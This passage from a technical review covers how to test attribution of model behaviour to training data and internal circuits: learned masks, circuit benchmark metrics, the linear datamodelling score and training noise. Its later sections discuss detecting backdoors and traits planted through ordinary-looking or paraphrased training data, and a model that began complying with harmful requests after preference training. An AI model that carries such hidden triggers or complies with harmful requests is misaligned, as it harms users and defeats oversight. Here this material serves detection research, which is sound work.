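All these methods need a measured score for each subset they fit. For the 24-group task, Heidari and colleagues trained roughly 4,000 small transformers, counting the test subsets and three random seeds. On AG News, they needed 4,608 fine-tuning runs to measure all 256 subsets of only eight units, because they repeated each subset with every combination of six settings and three seeds.

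Retraining 1,024 times is impractical for larger models. If one fine-tuning run takes an hour on eight GPUs, 1,024 runs take about 8,200 GPU-hours. If pretraining takes a month, 1,024 runs one after another would take 85 years. SPEX is even less suitable for retraining, because its usual settings would require about 17,600 runs for 24 groups. Larger slices reduce the number of units but hide any interactions within a slice. Researchers could also train smaller models. Baniecki and colleagues found that additive coefficients carried over from models with 30 million parameters to ones with 100 million, but this does not establish that interactions carry over too.

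A trial on internal parts requires only forward passes. At 1.7 seconds per trial, the 38,000 trials that SPEX needs for 1,000 units would take about 18 hours. For a dictionary of 2 million latents, however, ProxySPEX would need at least 84 million trials by the rule of thumb from the text experiments. Both methods also switch off half of the units in a typical trial, which would badly damage the model. A researcher would have to shortlist a few hundred latents first, probably with gradients, and the shortlist could miss latents that have good substitutes.

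## Learning which set of parts is enough

In the three-unit example, where $v = 6(a+b-ab)+4ac$, units $a$ and $c$ produce the full score of 10 without $b$. Finding such a set in a real network by testing every candidate is impractical, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 770 trillion sets of ten. The surrogate methods in the previous section fit a formula for $v$ and then search it. Mask learning uses gradient descent to search for the set without fitting a formula first.

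A mask gives every unit a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the unit keeps its normal activation, at 0 a baseline value replaces it, and in between the model blends the two. One backward pass gives the slope of the behaviour score with respect to every mask value, much as in attribution patching, but training repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Each new slope depends on how much of the other units the mask currently keeps, so training evaluates the units together, even though each still ends up with one number. Once the mask keeps $a$, for example, the slope for $b$ falls to zero and the slope for $c$ rises to 4.

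### Earlier masks

A researcher wants most mask values to end at 0 and the rest at 1. Arora and colleagues describe two common ways to achieve this. A sigmoid mask divides each unit's learned score by a temperature, then applies an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the temperature falls from 50 to 0.1 during training, the mask value for a score of 1 rises from 0.505 to 0.99995. A hard concrete mask adds random noise, stretches the result slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so many values land exactly on 0 or 1.

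Neither mask favours small sets by itself, so training usually includes a penalty for each unit kept. In the three-unit example, suppose training maximises $v$ minus $\lambda$ times the number of units kept. Any $\lambda$ between 0 and 4 selects $a$ and $c$, a $\lambda$ between 4 and 6 selects $a$ or $b$ alone, and a higher one selects nothing. The right $\lambda$ is hard to guess in a real model, because these thresholds are unknown and change with the scale of the behaviour score. There may also be set sizes that no $\lambda$ selects. For example, if $a$ and $c$ together scored 13 instead of 10, no $\lambda$ would select a single unit.

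Some methods set a target size and adjust the penalty during training until the mask reaches it. Each run gives a set of only one size, so Arora and colleagues had to train a series of masks to cover a range of sizes. This took about 50 times as much compute as their own method.

### Matryoshka attribution

That method, Matryoshka attribution (September 2026), replaces the penalty with a budget, the number of units to keep. Every unit starts with a score $s_i$ of 0. Each training step then goes as follows:

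1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $n-1$.
2. Take a prompt and a matched counterfactual prompt with a different answer, and record every unit's value on the counterfactual prompt.
3. Turn the scores into mask values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the number $c$ makes the mask values add up to $k$.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, but give each unit the output $\alpha_i h_i + (1-\alpha_i)h_i'$. Here $h_i$ is what the unit computes from its (possibly altered) inputs, and $h_i'$ is its counterfactual value.
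5. Calculate the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores so that this difference rises.

After training, the scores determine the order in which to keep the units. For example, if $a$, $c$ and $b$ have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask value without changing the order, so the best set of one size always contains the best set of any smaller size, and one training run covers every size.

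Nesting can rule out the best sets. Suppose one unit scores 5 alone, while two complementary units score 12 together and 0 alone. The best single unit is not in the best pair, so no single ordering gives the best set at both sizes. In practice this may not matter much. Arora and colleagues checked older masks trained separately for different sizes and found that, on average, 97 per cent of the units in a smaller set were also in a larger one for sigmoid masks, and 90 per cent for hard concrete masks.

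### From gradient attribution to a learned order

At the first step all scores are equal, so every mask value is $t = k/n$ and the model runs on an even blend of the two prompts' activations. Let $g_i(t)$ be the slope of the behaviour score with respect to unit $i$'s mask value at that blend, and $\bar g(t)$ the average slope over all units. Arora and colleagues show that, with plain gradient descent and many units, the average first update is proportional to

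$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\big[g_i(t)-\bar g(t)\big]\,dt .$$

This is integrated gradients with more weight on the middle of the path, minus the average over all units. If training stopped here, Matryoshka attribution would rank the units much like a gradient method would.

In the three-unit example, the weighted average slopes are still 5, 3 and 2, so the first update ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ last. As training continues, the mask value of $a$ grows. The slopes for $b$ and $c$ are $6-6a$ and $4a$, so once $a$ passes 0.6, keeping more of $c$ raises the score more than keeping more of $b$. Training then moves $c$ ahead of $b$. This changes the scores of the sets of one, two and three units from 6, 6 and 10 to 6, 10 and 10.

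The new order is better for choosing which units to keep, but it doesn't rank them by importance. It puts $b$ last because $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is in the set, even though $b$ alone scores as much as $a$ alone.

If two redundant units are exactly equal, the choice between them is arbitrary. Suppose the score is $v = 6(a+b-ab)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the units' mask values, and the budget is 1. Mask values of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 4.5, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 4.56, and 1 and 0 give 6. Any small difference between the mask values therefore grows during training, even if it comes only from the order of the prompts.

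### How the benchmark scores a circuit

*MIB* introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which researchers use to compare such methods. One of its tracks concerns circuits, sets of parts that are supposed to carry out a behaviour. This track uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, in 12 combinations of model and task. A circuit is made up of either nodes (attention heads, MLP layers and the model's input) or edges, where an edge is one node's contribution to the input of a later node.

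For a circuit $C_k$ made up of the $k$ highest-ranked units, faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when counterfactual values replace everything else:

$$f(C_k) = \frac{v(C_k)-v(\emptyset)}{v(N)-v(\emptyset)} .$$

A result of 0 means that keeping the circuit is no better than keeping nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the units, so that the comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, so lower is better.

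These two measures can disagree because a circuit can outperform the full model. If the example had a fourth unit $d$ that always lowered the score by 4, as a head that suppresses the right answer might, the full model would score 6. The circuit of $a$ and $c$ would still score 10, giving it a faithfulness of 1.67, and adding $d$ would lower its faithfulness to 1. The circuit therefore does better on CPR without $d$ but better on CMD with it. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR may be more useful for finding parts that make a model perform well on a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it.

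Edin and colleagues point out that CMD also has a problem. A method that ranks units by the absolute size of their effects will put $d$ near the top. Its small circuits then have low faithfulness and a poor CMD, even though the method correctly ranked $d$ as important.

Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can offset a failure at another. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, because circuits that keep 50 to 100 per cent of the units contribute half of it, while those that keep less than 10 per cent contribute only about a tenth. Even a random order scores about 0.25, since faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit contains every unit.

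Suppose one method has a faithfulness of 1 at every size, while another's is 0 up to a tenth of the units, 2 at a fifth and at a half, and 1 with all of them. The first method has a CPR of 1.00 and the second has 1.45, even though the second reproduces none of the behaviour with a tenth of the units.

Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness. At each circuit size, they measure how often the circuit still ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one, then average the results over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the units counts as much as going from 50 to 100 per cent. No circuit can score above 1. But compactness ignores effects too weak to change which answer the circuit ranks higher.

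### What the scores show

Arora and colleagues report that the edge version of Matryoshka attribution ranks first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does.

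The training loss explains much of this. The standard loss rewards an ever larger gap between the two answers. Across ten tasks, with nodes as units, Arora and colleagues got an average CPR of 1.67 with this loss and 0.98 with KL divergence, which penalises differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases. The high CPR therefore reflects the objective the mask was trained on, and is little evidence of how small a working circuit can be.

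The contrast is sharper for smaller units. The table compares integrated gradients with two versions of Matryoshka attribution, one that draws every budget equally often and one that draws small budgets more often. The edge results are averages over the benchmark's 12 combinations on its validation set. The other rows are averages over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, where each neuron or latent counts as a separate unit at each token.

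| Units | Measure | Integrated gradients | Matryoshka, equal budgets | Matryoshka, mostly small budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | CPR | 1.56 | 6.59 | 6.29 |
| Edges | Compactness | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| MLP neurons | CPR | 1.47 | 6.22 | 3.90 |
| MLP neurons | Compactness | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Latents | CPR | 1.20 | 5.83 | 3.73 |
| Latents | Compactness | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Matryoshka attribution is far ahead on CPR for all three kinds of unit. On compactness, the equal-budget version is always worse than integrated gradients, and the other version is at best slightly better. The extra training therefore helps little in finding the smallest set that still gives the right answer.

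For nodes, the equal-budget version averaged a CPR of 2.06 on the public test set, 0.77 higher than integrated gradients with ten steps. The two series of older masks scored within 0.21 of the equal-budget version. Most of the gain in CPR over gradients therefore comes from learning a mask at all, and Matryoshka attribution's main advantage over older masks is that it takes much less compute. It needed 500 backward passes per task for nodes, while integrated gradients with ten steps needed 1,000 to 10,000, and ablating the nodes one at a time took at least 63,000 forward passes.

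Tuning was still necessary. For neurons and latents, Arora and colleagues had to change a setting in Adam, the algorithm that updates the scores. With its usual setting, Adam divides out the size of each gradient, so the score of a unit with a tiny effect can change as much in one step as the score of a unit with a large effect.

The rankings from different methods were mostly similar for attention heads but differed for MLP layers. There, the weaker gradient methods gave rankings further from Matryoshka attribution's than single ablations, older masks and the better gradient methods did. Researchers who use a simple gradient estimate should therefore be most suspicious of its scores for MLP layers.

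Arora and colleagues also used the ranking from one task to choose circuits for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, rankings transferred well among subtraction, addition and calculating with months. The same two attention heads ranked high for all three tasks, and earlier research had also linked these heads to arithmetic. Such transfer is better evidence of a real mechanism than a high score on one task, because a set that merely fitted the quirks of one prompt template would be unlikely to work on other tasks. The same approach can score the weight changes made by fine-tuning, to find which ones account for a new behaviour.

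### Enough to keep or enough to remove

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) tested a rival method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's public test set. JuntaLearner also learns a score for each unit, but from the opposite intervention. At each step, it draws a set of attention heads, replaces their values with counterfactual ones, and raises the scores of heads whose replacement helps to destroy the behaviour. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and shrink during training, from 142 heads to 7 for Llama-3.1-8B.

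Whether JuntaLearner or Matryoshka attribution did better on the benchmark depended on the summary measure. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute most of that lead to circuits that outperform the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution was ahead again on a third measure, which caps faithfulness at 1 and gives more weight to small circuits. The researchers ran JuntaLearner only once per combination and without tuning, so small differences mean little.

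Their main experiments covered 15 combinations of model and task. They measured how much of the behaviour a small set of heads preserves, how much removing the set destroys, and the second measure minus the average damage to other tasks. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Preserved by keeping the set | Destroyed by removing it | Destroyed, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
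| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Replacing one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Matryoshka attribution does about as well as the others at finding heads to keep and worse at finding heads to remove, as expected from its training, which always replaces the units outside the set. When Arora and colleagues trained it to replace the units inside the set instead, it got better at finding heads to remove and worse at finding heads to keep. In the three-unit example, no single order could serve both purposes, because the pair to keep is $a$ and $c$ but the pair to remove is $a$ and $b$.

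The middle row gives less support to learned masks in general. Ranking heads by the effect of replacing each one separately worked almost as well as JuntaLearner's default settings on all three measures, even though self-repair should make such effects misleading. Joint training may matter more on some tasks than others. In *S^3martCirc* (2026), replacing the 35 parts of a Llama model that a learned mask selected lowered accuracy on the indirect-object task by 69 per cent, while replacing the roughly 48 parts selected by a method based on integrated gradients lowered it by less than 6 per cent.

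Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tried to stop backup heads from hiding the effect of the heads they stand in for. They held some later heads at their original values so that these couldn't compensate. In GPT-2 small, replacing the name mover heads had a smaller effect than replacing their backups (0.14 against 0.74), but a larger one when averaged over different choices of heads to hold fixed (1.16 against 0.60). However, holding every eligible head fixed during training made the resulting rankings worse on GPT-2 small and Llama, and their default settings don't do this.

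### Is a sufficient set an explanation?

A mask that passes these tests shows that one set of parts is enough, but there may be many other such sets. If a behaviour depends on ten steps and either of two heads can perform each step, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, smallest sufficient sets. A learned order puts only one of them first, and its scores cannot be used to tell that the others exist.

Repeating the training does not settle this, because runs that choose different substitutes could have equal scores. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution with three random seeds and got nearly the same average CPR each time, with a standard deviation of 0.04, but this does not show that the runs chose the same units. A more direct check is to train a second mask that must always replace the units found by the first. In the three-unit example, replacing $a$ and $c$ would show that $b$ can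 still produce a score of 6.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists minimality and completeness alongside faithfulness as requirements for a circuit. A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed, and complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. To test completeness, researchers ablate some of the circuit's parts in both the circuit and the full model, then check whether the two still behave alike. The circuit of $a$ and $c$ is faithful and minimal but fails this test, because without $a$ the circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 6.

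Which set is sufficient also depends on the intervention used to find it. Suppose the two prompts are the same sentence with different names. A head that computes the sentence's grammar has much the same output on both, so swapping its output barely changes the result and the mask will leave the head out. The resulting circuit can pick the right name when the rest of the model supplies the grammar. If the researcher sets the other heads to zero instead, that information is lost and the same circuit may fail. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can alter faithfulness considerably. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

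Gradient descent makes this problem worse because it searches for any mask that raises the score under the chosen replacement. A mask may score higher by freezing a suppressing head at a value that suits a different prompt, which is one way faithfulness can rise far above 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues divide a model's weights into subcomponents and apply a stricter standard to them. The important subcomponents have to be sufficient on a given input whichever of the others are also present. During training, a second optimisation looks for the partial ablations of the unimportant ones that do the most damage, so a set that works only under one particular replacement would fail. The circuit of $a$ and $c$ would also fail in the version with the suppressing unit $d$, because its score drops from 10 to 6 when $d$ is present. Adding $d$ to the set fixes this, but the standard still doesn't reveal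 the redundancy, because $a$, $c$ and $d$ score the same with or without $b$.

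## Testing whether an attribution is right

The learned masks in the last section were good at finding heads to keep and worse at finding heads to remove. Both results are valid because the two tests check different claims. Anyone judging an attribution therefore has to first identify the claim it is meant to support.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The scores rank the results of training on random subsets | Linear datamodelling score |
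| Removing these particular examples would have this effect | Remove them and retrain |
| This answer depends on a few top-ranked examples | Remove them in order until the answer changes |
| The method can find the data behind a behaviour | Plant a cause and look for it |
| The scores help to choose training data | Train on the chosen data and compare with a random choice |
| These internal parts are enough for the behaviour | Replace all the others and measure faithfulness |
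| This latent can change the behaviour | Steer with it |

Checking an attribution method's predictions against actual retraining typically takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, as *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out. Testing the method on a particular use, such as finding wrong labels, usually takes less compute but measures only part of the method's quality.

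### The linear datamodelling score

The developers of TRAK introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS) in 2023, and it has become the standard test for training data attribution. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the calculation, which goes as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (often half of the data).
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
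3. Train a model on each subset and record its behaviour score.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the behaviour scores, which is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order.
5. Repeat this for many test inputs and average the results.

Suppose there are four slices. Slices $a$ and $b$ are near-copies, and either is enough to add 6 to the behaviour score. Slice $c$ adds 2 and slice $d$ adds 1, so $v = 6(a+b-ab)+2c+d$. The leave-one-out effects are 0, 0, 2 and 1, and the Shapley values are 3, 3, 2 and 1. There are six subsets that contain half of the slices:

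| Subset | True score | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a, c | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| a, d | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| b, c | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| b, d | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| c, d | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The LDS is 0.09 for the leave-one-out effects and 0.39 for the Shapley values. Yet the leave-one-out effects are exactly right about deleting any single slice, while the Shapley values wrongly imply that deleting $a$ would lower the output by 3. No additive scores could reach an LDS of 1 here. To rank $a,d$ and $b,d$ above $a,b$, slice $d$ would need a higher score than either $a$ or $b$, and $c$ would need a higher score than $d$. Those scores would wrongly rank $c,d$ above $a,b$.

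The LDS uses only ranks, so it can't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. For example, multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) can be nearly perfect for attribution scores that fail badly on a particular group. Suppose that any one of 15 near-copies is enough to add 6 to the behaviour score, and that all other documents have additive effects. A random half of the data lacks all 15 copies less than once in 30,000 draws. A method that gives each copy a score of zero, and is right about everything else, will almost certainly get an LDS of 1. But it will predict that removing all 15 copies leaves the behaviour score unchanged, when removing them would actually lower it by 6. Small groups cause a similar problem. If a training set has 50,000 examples, errors in the scores of the ten that someone plans to remove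 may hardly change the predicted ranking of random halves.

Heidari and colleagues also object that different subset functions can have the same additive scores. The LDS can't distinguish between these functions, so it gives no credit to a method that also models interactions correctly. The researchers therefore also rank subsets by each surrogate's direct predictions. For an additive surrogate, this gives the same ranking as adding up the scores. The additive surrogate had a correlation of 0.341 with the true results in a test with eight groups of training data, but only 0.032 in their 12-group task, where answering a question requires three facts from different groups.

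The popularity of the LDS also affects how researchers build new methods. Dagli and colleagues call the part of STRIDE's training objective that encourages additive effects "LDS regularization". Their reported LDS is still a fair comparison with real retraining, but it can't show what the method loses by assuming additivity.

### Removing a chosen group

The direct way to check a claim about a group of training examples is to remove the group and retrain the model. This can give a very different result from testing on random subsets, as it did in the joint-removal test by Heidari and colleagues. The effect of removing a group of similar examples can be especially hard to predict, as Heo and colleagues found when summing the influences of individual examples.

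The choice of groups matters as much as the retraining. If a researcher tests only random groups, near-copies will rarely be removed together. Groups that share a source, topic or cluster are a harder test, and they are usually closer to what someone would remove in practice. It also helps to remove random groups of the same size for comparison, since a model may get worse just from having less data.

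In the brittleness test, the attribution method selects the group to remove. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes the test as counting how many of the most influential examples a researcher must remove to flip a prediction. Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels this way. A low count shows that the method found an effective group, but it gives no information about examples further down the ranking. The count may also not be the smallest possible, because a different group might flip the prediction with fewer removals.

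Researchers keep using the LDS despite its weaknesses because they can train a few hundred networks on random subsets of the training data once, then reuse them to test any number of methods on any number of inputs. A brittleness test needs new networks for every combination of method and test input, because each combination gives a different group of training examples to remove.

### Training noise

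Training runs on the same data differ because they usually start from different random parameters or use the examples in a different order. If a behaviour score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across such runs, the average of $R$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{R}$. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs.

Suppose a benchmark score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and removing a slice lowers it by 0.5 points on average. If a researcher trains one model with the slice and one without, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the measured difference may well have the wrong sign. Four runs of each kind reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. With 32 of each, it falls to 0.25 points, half the size of the effect.

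Noise also lowers the LDS, because even perfect attribution scores can't predict random differences between runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large this effect is. They define $\lambda$ as the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from using different subsets. If $\rho$ is the correlation that a method would have without training noise, the correlation measured with $R$ runs per subset is

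$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} .$$

The formula is for ordinary correlations, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way. Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for an image classifier trained from scratch and two fine-tuned language models. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last three columns show the share of the true correlation that remains, calculated from their estimates using the formula.

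| Model and data | $\lambda$ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A method with a true correlation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would therefore show a correlation of 0.24 with one run per subset and 0.39 with five. Two published scores are hard to compare unless both are based on the same number of runs per subset.

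But a low LDS is not always due to noise. Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC influence functions on WikiText-2, using five runs per subset. Correcting for noise with the formula would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the gap between EK-FAC and a perfect LDS must come from errors in its attribution scores or from effects that no additive scores could represent.

Vary and colleagues correct for the noise without averaging it away. They train at least two models on each subset and estimate the noise variance from the differences between them. For example, suppose the averages of two runs have a variance of 1.5 across subsets, and runs on the same subset have an average variance of 1.0. Averaging two runs halves that noise to 0.5, so the variance due to the data is $1.5-0.5=1.0$. A measured correlation of 0.40 is then corrected to $0.40\times\sqrt{1.5/1.0}$, or 0.49.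 With two runs per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-run LDS just as accurately using between a fifth and a half of the training runs.

They also correct a smaller error, which pulls the rank correlation towards zero when few subsets are used. In tests of TRAK on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the usual estimate from 96.

These corrections work for an average over many subsets, but they don't reveal the effect of a single example. On CIFAR-10, swapping one random half of the training images for another changes the behaviour score less than changing the seed does, and one image has far less effect than half the dataset. As a rough illustration, suppose all 50,000 images have effects of the same size, half of them positive and half negative. With $\lambda = 3.43$, it would take about 340,000 runs with a given image and as many without it before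 its effect was twice the standard error. One retraining run without a typical image is therefore practically useless as a check, though some images have much larger effects, especially on a test image they closely resemble.

The average over runs can also hide an effect. Suppose two runs with a slice score 4 and 6, and two runs without it score 0 and 10. The average is 5 either way, but removing the slice made the scores vary much more. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* mentions earlier work that treats an attribution score as a random variable instead of a single number. Its distribution can show how often an example helps, as well as how much it helps on average. If the question is about one released model, the average over many hypothetical runs may not describe what happened in the run that produced it.

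### Planted causes

For most behaviours, nobody knows which training examples are responsible. A planted-cause test avoids this problem by adding examples known to produce a behaviour, training a model, and checking whether the attribution method ranks those examples highly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* includes such a test with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

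Knowing which examples were added doesn't tell us what effect each one had. If 100 planted documents teach the same thing, the model might behave the same with only 50 of them. Retrieving all 100 is a good result for someone who wants to clean the dataset, but it doesn't show that each document has a measurable effect by itself.

Planted examples can also be too easy to find. If each one contains the same odd phrase, a text search will find them as well as any attribution method. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, created a harder case, in which a trait passes from one model to another through ordinary-looking training data, even when a model paraphrases every example.

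Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used these datasets to test attribution methods in *GhostBusters* (November 2026). They point out that asking a language model to judge each document can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but that judging is much harder when the signal is faint and spread over many documents. They report that their method, GradDiff, which looks for differences in gradients, can identify the planted trait without anyone specifying it in advance.

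Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) gives more detailed results second-hand. Barlark is a satirical site whose articles are written by a language model, so its figures need checking against the original study. By its account, the researchers gave a teacher model a liking for one of four subjects: Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher answered ordinary prompts, a filter removed open references to the subject, and a student model then trained on the answers. Each of the 4,000 answers was paired with a clean one for comparison, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

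The latents used to describe GradDiff's findings were labelled British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, and each label fits one of the four subjects. A method that compared activations instead of gradients gave labels less clearly related to the subjects.

The researchers also tested whether attribution could pick out the documents that mattered most. They replaced 1 per cent of the planted answers with clean ones, retrained the student and measured how often it mentioned the subject:

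| How the replaced answers were chosen | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| SwapMagic, the study's new method | 31% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| Random choice | 61% |

If these figures are right, the judge did only slightly better than chance at finding the most influential 1 per cent, while two attribution methods cut the mention rate by almost half. But Barlark also reports that, when the researchers already knew the subject, the judge and MAGIC were the best methods for removing it.

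Attribution was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, partly because every planted answer had a clean counterpart, and ordinary training data has no such pairs. According to Barlark, the researchers call the task unrealistically favourable. The methods also took a lot of compute. The results are encouraging evidence that gradients contain information about subtle traits, but they don't show that the same methods would find the source of a trait nobody planted.

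Planted-trait experiments also need controls. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that fine-tuning on almost any data changes how a model answers open-ended questions such as "What is your favourite tree?" If a student trained on answers from a teacher that prefers oak chooses oak 12 per cent of the time, that preference may not have come from the teacher. A researcher can train other students on answers from teachers that prefer pine, maple or birch, then measure every student's preference for every tree. If the other students also choose oak 12 per cent of the time, the teacher's preference did not transfer. Reporting the whole table also makes it harder to publish only the traits that transferred.

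### Behaviours nobody planted

When a behaviour arises naturally in training, there is no known list of the examples that caused it, so the best available test is usually to remove the suspected data, retrain, and see whether the behaviour weakens. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran this test on OLMo 2 7B in *Probe based data attribution*. During preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, the model had begun to comply with certain harmful requests that it previously refused. Goodfire flagged the examples responsible using a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations.

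Retraining without the flagged examples reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent without harming general performance. Goodfire reports that the probe did better than gradient-based methods and a language-model judge, at a tenth of the cost once it had been trained. These are the company's own results for one behaviour in one model, but they are valuable because they link the scores to a change in a behaviour that arose by itself. The remaining 37 per cent could come from examples the probe missed, or from others that began to produce the behaviour once the flagged ones were removed.

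Removing data can also fail because the cause lies in an earlier stage of training. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates unwanted traits in Google's Gemini models, such as expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example answers. One hypothesis in the study is that pretraining has already locked a trait in, so that any fine-tuning data would produce an assistant with it. If this were true, an attribution method would still rank the fine-tuning examples, but removing the top ones would not remove the trait. Fine-tuning the model on answers from an entirely different model tests this hypothesis. If the trait remains, the original fine-tuning answers are unlikely to be its source.

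### Simple baselines

An attribution method that takes thousands of GPU-hours should at least beat a search for similar text, but in data selection it often doesn't. Selecting data with STRIDE was barely better than comparing word frequencies, and Heo and colleagues' influence scores did worse than two similarity methods on school mathematics problems. Texts that resemble a benchmark are often good training data for it, so a similarity method can select useful data without estimating any text's influence.

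These baselines have more trouble predicting the results of retraining. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) tested methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, by training it on 100 random subsets of each of four datasets. Earlier methods that compare internal representations of texts had a low LDS. AirRep, which trains its representations specifically for attribution, did best on all four datasets and beat LoGra, a strong gradient-based method. So representations can be enough to predict influence, but ordinary similarity predicted it poorly.

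Whether a language-model judge is good enough depends mainly on how visible the cause is. A judge can recognise a document that openly praises Stalin and explain its choice. But it has no obvious way to determine whether the model had already learned the same thing from other documents, or whether a document with no visible connection to the behaviour had an effect. The most informative comparison retrains the model separately after removing the same number of documents chosen by the attribution method, by the judge, or at random.

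### Stability and transfer to larger models

Repeating an attribution is a useful check even when retraining on chosen subsets would take too much compute. Many methods are themselves random, for example in the choice of trained model or random projection. Vary and colleagues show that this randomness lowers the LDS according to a similar formula, and that averaging the scores from several runs raises it. If the random error in one run's scores has the same variance as the signal, a single run gets 71 per cent of the correlation that unlimited averaging would reach, and ten runs get 95 per cent. In most of their tests, two runs were enough to predict the LDS of much larger averages to within 0.01. The exception was the version of TRAK that uses one trained model per run, which needed five runs on CIFAR-10.

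Averaging removes only the random part of the error. A method that ranked documents by length would give the same wrong ranking every time. Instability is therefore more informative than stability, because if rankings barely agree between seeds, as with the Shapley values in Wang and Jia's experiment, nobody can rely on any one of them.

The equivalent check for internal parts is to repeat the ablations with another baseline and see whether the ranking changes. Latents need one more check, because a second sparse autoencoder may divide the same activations differently. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for legal language with an effect of 6, and a larger dictionary has three latents for contracts, courts and statutes with effects of 2 each. The individual scores differ, but the total is 6 in both dictionaries. A researcher should therefore compare the effects of matching groups of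 latents, preferably by ablating each group as a whole.

The main weakness in much of the evidence on training data is that results from small models may not transfer to larger ones. The CIFAR-10 test by Vary and colleagues used 12,000 trained networks, and each of their language-model tests used 8,000 fine-tuning runs. That many runs are possible only with small models, such as their GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. A high LDS at that size doesn't establish that the method works on a model a thousand times larger, which may learn from examples that the small model couldn't use.

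Baniecki and colleagues' data mixtures are some of the better evidence that scores transfer from small models to larger ones, since mixtures chosen with small proxies improved models of up to 4 billion parameters. But a good mixture needs only roughly correct scores for the best domains, so it would still work if the small models gave the wrong size for every effect or the wrong order for the weaker domains. To check a specific claim about a large model, a developer could compute the scores at two or three smaller sizes to see whether they converge, then train the large model with and without one slice that the scores rank highly. This test needs repeated runs if the predicted effect is small, and most developers can afford only one run of a model that large.
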